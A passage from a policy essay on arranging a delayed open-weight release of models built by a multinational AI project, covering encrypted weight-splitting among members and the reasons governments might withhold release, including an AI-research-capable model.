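The release should not depend on the project's goodwill. Under Forethought's plan, the weights would be encrypted and divided among the founding members so that no country could use them alone. States could adapt this by depositing each model with several countries and giving them the right to publish it on the agreed date.

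Governments would have serious reasons to refuse an open release. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes holding open models back, but accepts that users can remove their safeguards and that a developer may be unable to withdraw a model if a danger appears later. It also says the risks of models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, which makes a delayed release easier to defend than an immediate one. Lambert, writing in Interconnects AI in July 2026, thought the United States was likely to ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models well above the level of GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2, even with no single project to protect.

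The first model that could do AI research by itself would be the hardest to get released. Aschenbrenner fears that a rival who stole such a model could use it to start its own intelligence explosion. A rival who downloaded it could do the same. A project might agree to publish everything older but insist on withholding that model and its successors. The fallback would then stop improving just as the project's progress became fastest.
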